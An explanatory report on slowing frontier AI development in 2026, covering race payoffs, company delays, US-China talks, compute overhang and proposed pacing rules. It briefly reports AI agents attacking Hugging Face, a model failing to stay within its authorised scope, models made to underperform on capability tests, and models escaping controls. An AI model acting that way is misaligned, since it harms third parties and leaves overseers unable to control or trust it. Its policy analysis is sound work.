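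Suppose a company progresses at twice the old pace with AI's help and at 1.2 times the old pace without it, as METR's figures for Anthropic suggest. If it is three months ahead of an equally fast rival, its lead equals six months of progress at the old pace. If only the leader stopped using AI in its research, that lead would shrink by 0.8 months of old-pace progress each month, and the rival would catch up after seven and a half months. If the leader stopped all development, the rival would catch up after three months.

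### Two companies and a prize

Suppose companies A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and each chooses whether to pace its development or race. If they make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one races, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 10 percent if both pace, 30 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Each entry in the table shows the companies' shares multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, with A's result first. All the numbers are invented.

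| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| **A races** | 56, 14 | 30, 30 |

A gets more by racing than by pacing, whether B paces (56 versus 45) or races (30 versus 14). The same is true for B, so both race and get 30 each, though they would get 45 each if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A company that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to race, because it believes the world is safer if it leads. Its rival may believe the same about itself. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers until competitors copy them. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

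Verification changes the incentives. If each company could see at once that the other was racing, and would respond by racing too, neither could race alone. They would be choosing between 45 each and 30 each. The checks need not be instant. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over time, and B discovers A's racing after a fraction *d* of the period. A then gets

56*d* + 30(1 − *d*),

which is more than 45 only if *d* is above about 0.58. A would have to hide its racing for more than half the period to gain anything. This is the purpose of the embedded evaluators (outside examiners with access close to that of staff) in Amodei's September plan, where he calls them the key step for verifying a commitment to pace.

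Companies can't simply make such a deal among themselves, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Critics also distrust the companies' motives. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the view of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, that established companies would write the rules for frontier laboratories and shut everyone else out. His objection is stronger against expensive licensing rules than against pacing itself, because limiting how fast the leaders improve would help newcomers catch up.

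Fear of losing control can also change the choice. If A thinks the chance that racing alone would cause a catastrophe is above about 44 percent, it should pace as long as B does. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 instead of zero, the threshold falls to 25 percent. But if B thinks the danger is small, it will race, and A may then decide that racing is the lesser evil. Senior people at the companies are voicing the fear more openly. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

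Now suppose A has a large lead. It gets 80 if both companies make the same choice, 70 if it paces while B races, and 90 if it races while B paces. The chances of catastrophe are the same as before.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 72, 18 | 49, 21 |
| **A races** | 63, 7 | 48, 12 |

A now does better by pacing, whatever B does. B still does better by racing, so the risk falls only from 40 to 30 percent. But A would gain 23 if B paced too, while B would lose only 3, so A could compensate B for pacing and still come out ahead. A company might offer access to its models, and a country might offer chips.

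### How long are the leads?

These incentives depend on how far ahead the leaders are. The table compares Amodei's estimates, which Mathur reports, with others from Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run.

| Gap | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading US companies | Often a few months | Amodei, November 2026 |
| Between US and Chinese models | Generally 6 to 12 months | Amodei, November 2026 |
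| Between US and Chinese models | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| Between the best models and open-weight ones | About 3 months on average | Epoch AI, late 2025 |
| Between the best closed and open-weight models | 4 to 8 months | UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 |

Amodei has an interest in the first two figures, because short leads make his company's delay look more generous. Epoch's average for China supports the second. The estimates from Epoch and the institute predate this year's acceleration, so they may be out of date. Open-weight models trail by less than Chinese ones, even though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, probably because the averages cover different periods and some earlier open-weight models were American.

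The American companies are close together in a recent ranking. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, it reported that the model scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. That score put the model third, just behind larger and slower models, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. In Google's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 57, according to Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*. A gap in points doesn't convert directly into a lead in months, and no public ranking includes models that companies still use only internally.

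A developer that wants to stay ahead can delay by no more than its lead. With a seven-month lead over an equally fast rival, it could stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14. Either way, it would reach each later milestone seven months later than it otherwise would have, at the same time as its rival. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He estimates that the American lead over China would allow a delay of a year at most.

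The limit is less strict if followers depend on the leader. Followers read its papers, imitate its products and train their models on its models' answers. Suppose half of a follower's speed comes from this copying. If the leader halves its pace, the follower drops to three quarters of its old speed and takes 28 months to close a seven-month gap. By then the leader will have delayed by 14 months, twice its lead. Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from copying.

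### Trump, Huang and what a lead is for

Donald Trump opposes rules that would slow AI. He has said that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (his term for AI) and any rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yet he doesn't dismiss the danger. "We have to watch it. We have to be careful," he said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, VOA reports.

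Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, said in a statement in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was "vital that America wins by racing ahead". He has also argued that gloomy predictions discourage the investment that would make AI safer. Safety researchers do need capable models and chips, but more investment does not guarantee that safety work gets a larger share. Nvidia also profits from a race, and its importance to the stock market gives Huang's view political weight. Huang resigned abruptly in November, and Mowshowitz writes that the market then fell so far that Trump intervened to reinstate him.

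The usual reply is that a lead protects people only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. A country that goes at full speed regardless of its lead will reach a dangerous capability at least as early as it would in a close race, with no extra time to prepare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggests another use for a lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his argument that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But defenders benefit most if they get a new model before attackers do, which usually means delaying its general release. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as later writing that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

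Theft could also erase a lead of 6 to 12 months immediately, if a Chinese group copied the weights of a new model. Anthropic's latest delay was partly meant to protect its model weights. If preventing theft were the only benefit, a six-week delay would have to cut the chance of theft by 12.5 to 25 percentage points to save as much of the lead, on average, as it used up. That is a large reduction to expect from six weeks' work, though the same weeks also go into alignment.

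### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The payoff tables predict this choice, because a company that slows down alone loses a lot when its rivals are level with it, but can bear the loss when it is far ahead. In June Anthropic promised to slow down if its rivals did too, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

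OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for its rivals. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Another incident in September led it to pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

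Anthropic then postponed the start of pretraining for its own next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards in January, and it has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker.

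Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. The blog still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors of one of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Embedded evaluators have now begun work at the company, so an outsider might be able to confirm the new date, but could not easily establish whether the run would otherwise have started in November.

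Rivals kept releasing models throughout. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, around the time of OpenAI's second pause. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October and replaced it seven weeks later with Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model. Artificial Analysis considered Neon a small improvement over the larger Gemini 4 Carbon, though several programmers Mowshowitz quotes were very impressed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Google compared Neon with GPT-6.2 Sol, so OpenAI must have released Sol within about seven weeks of the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

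The public evidence doesn't show that the delays caused any of these releases. Google released Neon 23 days after Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay. That is too little time to train a large model, so Google must have started work on it well before then. Google could have brought the launch forward to take advantage of Anthropic's trouble, but nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI's new models could be repaired versions of the one it shelved or the result of work already under way.

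The rise of about 7 percent in Anthropic's shares on the day Amodei announced the delay is weak evidence of what investors thought it would cost, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. Better evidence would be that a rival moved up a training run or bought more chips in response, or that customers left because Anthropic's next model was late. The effects of the delay should appear later, when the model Anthropic would have started in November is due.

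The year's events do count against the strongest version of the race argument, in which any company that slows down alone falls behind. Two leading companies slowed down alone, and in November their models were still within a few points of Google's. However, both stopped only part of their work and kept selling new models, and the known delays lasted weeks or a few months. A year without new training runs would be a much harder test. There is also no sign that Google matched either company's delay, even though its executive Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that it was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

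### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A federal law could in principle make American companies slow down together. Slowing down with China would require an agreement between governments that distrust each other, and their first attempt to discuss the danger went badly. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2023 to begin talks on AI, but when officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials "naturally" see American proposals for limits as "a trap". The two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest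 in continuing the talks until Mythos alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

In September, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Bessent expected the talks to cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for governing AI but wants the United Nations to have the central role.

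The incident channel still needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need its own system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He suggests they would probably use the channel if an agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

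In November Bessent said the countries were setting up the channel and expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The dialogue's next exchange was due that month, but neither government appears to have reported a formal session by early December. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

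This agreement goes further than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the meeting included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese state news agency gave a broader and vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

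Defence officials from both countries also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss communication in a crisis. But Beijing suspended an earlier military hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited after the countries agreed to restore it in 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A government can cut off an AI channel just as easily, and might do so when tension is high and a mistaken accusation would be most dangerous.

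Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. The talks could make such a limit easier to reach by showing each side that the other is worried too. Xi's words in Shenzhen are at least a change from what American officials heard in Switzerland. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep going. He thinks the September agreements may be about as much as the relationship allows now.

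Export controls make this harder. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. If so, the controls could lengthen the American lead and give American companies more room to slow down. But they also reinforce China's suspicion that the United States wants to hold it back. Amodei would keep the controls while seeking cooperation on safety. Another approach, based on the second payoff table, is for the leader to relax some controls in return for verified limits. But if China broke the deal after receiving the chips, the United States could not recover its lost lead.

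Amodei rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

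The risk would depend on how long the negotiations took. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow took eight months to agree on a hotline, a far simpler matter. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a complete American pause of that length would more than use up the average American lead of seven months. A pause limited to two months would use less than a third of that lead, and could show whether Beijing was willing to begin talks on the speed of AI development.

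## Would a delay lead to a larger jump later?

Another objection to delay is that it could make later progress more sudden. If developers stopped training larger models for a year but kept buying chips, they could train a much larger one as soon as the pause ended. Society would have an extra year to prepare, but would then face a year's worth of improvements at once, without being able to learn from each one before the next arrived.

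### A year's growth in one step

This kind of overhang builds up while a rule stops developers from training models above a certain size. Factories keep making chips and companies keep buying them. Researchers find better methods by experimenting on the smaller models the rule allows. When the rule ends, developers use all the new chips and methods in a single training run.

Suppose the largest feasible training run grows fivefold a year, a little faster than the fourfold growth that *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* cites from Epoch AI. Without a stop, it would grow by about 14 percent a month. If training stopped but chip purchases continued, the next run could be five times as large as the last after one year, and 25 times as large after two. If better methods also tripled what developers could get out of each chip during a one-year stop, the next run could be equivalent to one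 with 15 times as much compute as the last.

The later jump would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, notes that the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a developer who waited a year and spent the same amount on a training run would get only 1.3 times as much compute. Most of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute therefore depends on companies spending more.

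| Chips during a one-year stop | Largest run at restart | Ordinary growth this equals |
|---|---|---|
| Companies buy as many as they would have without a stop | 5 times the last | 12 months |
| Available compute grows 2.2-fold | 2.2 times the last | 6 months |
| Spending on each run stays flat, but chips improve | 1.3 times the last | 2 months |
| No new or better chips | Same as the last | None |

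Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks. At fivefold annual growth, that delay would allow a run about 20 percent larger, which is a small increase.

### The first day of automated research

A rule that restricted only AI's part in research would build up a different overhang, because companies would keep adding chips, which limit how many AI researchers they can run. Suppose a company could run 10,000 AI researchers today, but a rule forbids it for a year while its stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, as the world's does. On the day the rule ended, it could run 33,000. Without the rule, it would have reached that number by adding about 10 percent a month, and its staff would have seen what went wrong with 10,000 before they had to supervise 33,000.

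The company would also have 3.3 times as many chips for experiments. If researchers and chips substitute for each other as poorly as in the earlier example (an elasticity of 0.5), an unlimited supply of AI researchers would double research output if it arrived today, or multiply it by 4.3 if it arrived after the year's wait.

Christiano considered the reverse case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). If developers had trained GPT-4 in 2012, using a larger number of worse computers, AI would already have been using much more of the world's hardware. That would have left less room to add copies, so he thought an intelligence explosion would plausibly have gone several times more slowly.

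### The case for getting there early

If spare chips make takeoff faster, it may be safer to reach AGI while chips are still scarce. Altman made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. A short timeline would mean "less of a compute overhang" and, he thought, easier coordination. A slow takeoff would give people time to learn from experience how to make AI safe and adapt to it.

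A commenter on *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety* points out that this kind of argument assumes a fixed arrival date for superintelligence. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2047, starting takeoff in 2040 rather than 2045 would help, because takeoff would last seven years instead of two. But the arrival date isn't fixed. If starting in 2040 brought superintelligence in 2042, takeoff would still last only two years, and society would have five fewer years to prepare.

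Altman's own plans also weakened his argument. By early 2024, news reports said he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety* contrasts those plans with his earlier hope for a small compute overhang. Even chips in use can add to an overhang, because developers can move them from serving customers to running automated AI researchers. If the world's stock of chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since he published the essay, it is now about 90 times as large, and the chance to reach AGI with few chips in the world has passed.

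OpenAI has since become more interested in limiting speed directly. This year it paused some of its own training, helped word the July statement on pacing, and in November published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other developers to publish the same figures and proposed using them to measure pacing.

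Christiano's 2023 argument was more cautious than Altman's. He guessed that speeding up AI agents by one day would slow later progress by half a day, because developers would already have made some of the easy improvements. He found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He also thought an extra day once AI was very powerful would be worth about two earlier days, since researchers could study real dangers and governments would take them seriously. On those figures, the half day gained later would be worth about as much as the full day lost earlier.

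The same reasoning applies to delay. Let *k* be the share of a delay that faster progress later takes back, and *v* the value of a later year compared with a year now. Each year of delay then gains

1 − *kv*

years of preparation, measured in today's years. With Christiano's guesses, *k* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the gain is zero. He did not think all progress worked this way. In his view, making more or better chips early would speed up later progress too, which is a further reason to doubt that expanding chip production makes takeoff slower.

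In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture criticises Christiano's reasoning. It says there is no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities, and warns that many small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher reasoned the same way. Christiano himself thought in 2023 that further acceleration was probably harmful on balance, though less so than people assumed.

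Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano now wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets, and that he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. This is compatible with his earlier argument that time is more valuable later, when AI is powerful, because he thinks that time has nearly come.

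### What the 2023 debate got right

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do good as effectively as possible, held a debate on whether to campaign for an AI pause. According to the announcement, *Debate series should we push for a pause on the development*, the debate opened with an overview of how a pause might work, a policy proposal and Belrose's case against a pause.

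Belrose's main concern was that safety researchers need to test their ideas on capable systems and correct what goes wrong. A sudden jump leaves them less time to do this, and during a pause they would have only models no stronger than GPT-4 to work with. She compared this to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and relied on theory and toy experiments that, in her view, achieved little.

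The second part of her argument is weaker today because researchers could keep studying and using current models during a stop. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that businesses could also keep finding new uses for these models, so people would keep learning what AI does.

The public might not learn enough during a delay to support strict rules. Patel introduced a November debate between the AI researchers Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake" (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Seeing more capable models might persuade the public, but by then there could be little time left to act.

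On the other side of the 2023 debate, Manheim (2023) argued in *What's in a Pause?* that nobody can usefully agree or disagree with a moratorium until they know what it includes. In the overhang argument, for example, the jump depends on whether the moratorium also limits chips. Belrose thought most proposals would not limit chip development, because gamers and scientists use the same hardware. Critics in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* defended a pause as a temporary step towards stronger international regulation, and Belrose asked what would happen if that regulation never came.

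### Would the chips and ideas keep piling up?

Companies might buy fewer chips during a delay because they would have no new large models to train. But they also need chips to serve customers, and demand for existing models could keep growing. Investment would probably fall more during a long delay than during one that everyone expected to end in six months. A short, predictable delay could therefore leave companies with almost as many chips as they would have had without it.

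Ideas are less likely to accumulate at the usual pace during a delay, because researchers need experiments to find out which ones work at full scale. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, chips alone cannot make up for missing research. In that case, banning large experiments would reduce the jump more than banning only large final training runs.

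*Against "argument from overhang risk"* similarly argues that a pause would probably slow hardware production, the arrival of new researchers and other inputs together, so shortages would remain when it ended. A commenter replied that three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times better than the last, could make a dollar buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. But Nvidia's previous two generations of gaming chips came out about two years apart, and Belrose's historical rate gives only a 2.3-fold improvement in three years.

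There is little evidence from other technologies that a delay leads to a jump later. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which progress stopped and then caught up quickly, and concluded that there were none. After readers suggested warships, a follow-up comment on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* described data on naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011. The American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, seemed to show an overhang between the world wars, when treaties limited warships, but the other great powers did not. Countries preparing for war also have reason to build ships quickly whether or not treaties had limited them before. AI may differ from most technologies, though, because chips get cheaper even when nobody is training frontier models.

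AI Impacts also describes two extreme possibilities. A developer that stops and then restarts might immediately catch up to where it would have been (*k* = 1), or it might resume at its old rate from where it stopped (*k* = 0). The true value is probably in between. This creates a problem for critics who say that a company would lose its lead by stopping and also make a huge jump when it restarts, because a huge jump would give it back much of its lead.

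### Speed limits and gradual restarts

A speed limit lets researchers and the public see a series of stronger models, but it can still build up an overhang. Suppose a rule lets the largest training run double each year, while available chips would allow it to grow fivefold. After three years, developers could carry out a training run about 16 times larger than the rule permits, compared with a 125-fold gap after a complete stop. If the limit collapsed or somebody evaded it, even the 16-fold gap would allow a large jump.

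Gradually lifting a stop spreads out the change. After the one-year stop with its fivefold gap, a rule could let training runs grow tenfold a year until they caught up with available chips, which would take about 2.3 years. Belrose accepts that a gradual restart would help, but notes that growth would still be faster than if nobody had stopped. She also expects the decision to become a political fight with little connection to safety research, which could make the restart sudden. Writing the restart schedule into the original rule could reduce that risk.

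A long delay makes the overhang problem much harder. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this but does not predict it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready. At Belrose's rate of improvement, the same money would buy 16 times as much compute after ten years, a gain equal to less than two years of fivefold annual growth. If spending also rose enough to sustain fivefold annual growth throughout the decade, the gain would be nearly ten million-fold, so a plan of this length has to deal with the supply of chips.

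### When delay gains time

Nobody appears to have measured *k* for AI, but the cases in the first table suggest its rough range. It is 1 if chip buying continues as if there were no stop, 0.5 with halfway growth, and about 0.17 with flat spending. The next table shows the net gain from a one-year stop, in months at their present value.

| Share of the delay lost later, *k* | Later time worth the same, *v* = 1 | Worth twice as much, *v* = 2 | Worth four times as much, *v* = 4 |
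|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −12 | −36 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | −12 |
| 0.17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A delay works best when it limits chips and large experiments as well as final training runs, and when developers restart gradually. It is also more useful if AI is already powerful enough for researchers to study its dangers. Most of the preparation should be work that people can do with existing models, such as securing computer systems and writing laws.

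A delay is likely to lose useful time if it comes early, when models are too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and if chips and ideas accumulate until everyone restarts at once. It also loses time if rivals keep going and force a hurried restart, or if governments postpone their preparations. In the top row of the table, the extra year doesn't help even when later time is worth no more than time now.

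The calculation leaves out the benefit of being better able to slow down again later. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents Christiano's case for slowing down now until developers have the security, governance and risk management to do so. A company that can't stop thieves from copying its model may be unable to pause at the most dangerous moment, because the thieves would continue developing it. If a year's delay now led to security good enough for a six-month pause at that point, the delay would be worthwhile even if faster progress later took back half of it and later time were worth twice as much.

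## How could AI's part in AI development be slowed, and could anyone check?

People who agree that AI companies should slow down may still disagree about which work should stop. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone designs a better one first. Most proposals use one or more of five kinds of rule.

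| Rule | What it limits | What triggers it | Who would enforce it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All work that makes frontier models more capable | A start date | Government, with auditors | Training in secret or abroad |
| Compute limit | Chips for capability research | A start date | Auditors who check usage logs | Hiding chips or mislabelling work |
| Capability threshold | Training or use of models above a stated level | A test result | A government agency or licensed assessors | Choosing easy tests or making a model underperform |
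| Human approval | Decisions that AI can make alone in research | Each important decision | Managers, with outside spot checks | Approving work without reading it |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model in AI research | The end of its training | The company now, an agency under a future law | Calling the model unfinished or the research "safety" |

### A full pause

Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The AI Futures Project also wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already described how a government might do this. The government would forbid companies to improve any frontier model, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce the ban would be to make companies use all their compute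 to run existing models for customers.

Such a rule is easy to check because an auditor doesn't have to decide whether an experiment is about safety or capabilities. But taken literally, it would also stop safety experiments. Lifland and colleagues treat it as a stopgap until a government can introduce rules that let training resume. They think the US government could require some form of pacing with almost no further preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

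A company might try to disguise training as running a model for customers. Reinforcement learning makes this easier because much of it consists of a model answering questions, which uses chips in the same way as answering a customer. An auditor would therefore have to confirm that the customers were real and that their conversations were not used for training.

Deciding when to end a pause is harder. If it is meant to last until alignment is "much better", someone has to judge when that is, and companies losing money would press for a lenient judgement. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. On thezvi, Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would show whether he objects to any pause or only to one that others don't join.

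### Rationing compute

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* letting companies keep all their chips but having them use fewer to make models more capable. In their illustration, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent for serving customers. After the change, it uses 19 percent for capability research and 51 percent for serving customers, and more goes to safety work and detecting misuse.

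As a rough estimate using the earlier growth model, if research effort fell in proportion to compute and progress depended on effort to the power of 0.6, cutting the share from 64 to 19 percent would slow progress to about 48 percent of its previous pace. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

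A percentage cap also gets weaker as companies buy chips. If a company's chip stock grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, 15 percent of it would exceed 64 percent of the original stock after about 15 months. A cap set at a fixed amount avoids this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting AI research to 10 percent of the compute spending at the end of 2026, or to zero.

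To make a cap verifiable, Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. The auditor can detect unlogged hours by counting chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs account for only 60 million, including idle time, the auditor should ask about the other 12 million. This works only if the auditor knows how many chips the company owns and rents, including those in other countries.

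Capability research mislabelled as safety research is harder to find. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, though they admit they can't define the boundary precisely. Their rule closes a loophole, but it also counts some useful safety research against the limited allowance for capability research.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a different way to handle the boundary. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. It would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Few companies would hide a valuable capability discovery in work that their rivals could read. But foreign rivals could read it too, and safety research often produces methods that make models more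 useful.

Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead over China, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they probably wouldn't eliminate it. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

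### Stopping at a threshold

Amodei prefers to tie the pace of development to what models can do. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he suggests checkpoints at which the developer of a model that reaches a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. In his November essay, he proposes letting regulators block training or deployment when safeguards have not kept up. For example, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might need much stronger protection against theft and misuse.

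A limit on risk would let developers continue whenever they had shown that continuing was safe. It would also give them a reason to choose safer methods, even if those methods used more compute. Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run limit on risk the ideal system, but think it needs more preparation than the other rules. Their example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that took exactly that risk every month would reach a total of about 11 percent in a year.

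Nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under pressure to let companies proceed, and their approval might falsely reassure the public. They might also treat one company more leniently than another for reasons unrelated to safety.

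Westover also thinks that this kind of rule could stop companies too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than you thought. A company might also develop a method that is safe when the company uses it but dangerous if somebody steals it. Blocking the finished model would not recover the stolen method.

These are good reasons not to rely on thresholds alone, but assessments can still be useful. If a test shows that a model helps attackers or escapes its controls, a government has a reason to stop its release, even if passing the test would prove little. Lifland thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable, but he would still rather give the government this power than let companies weigh the risks to the public for themselves.

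### A person has to approve it

Another approach is to require a person to understand and approve important research decisions. Companies could still use AI to write code and suggest experiments, but a named researcher would be responsible for any decision to run a large experiment, change how a model learns, or adopt an AI-designed method.

Requiring human approval limits how fast AI can help build AI, because people can read only so much. Suppose 100 researchers at a company each spend eight hours a day reviewing proposals from AI systems. If the systems submit 1,000 proposals a day, the researchers can spend 48 minutes on each. If they submit 10,000, that falls to less than five minutes. The company must then reject most proposals unread, group them into larger decisions, or approve work that nobody has understood.

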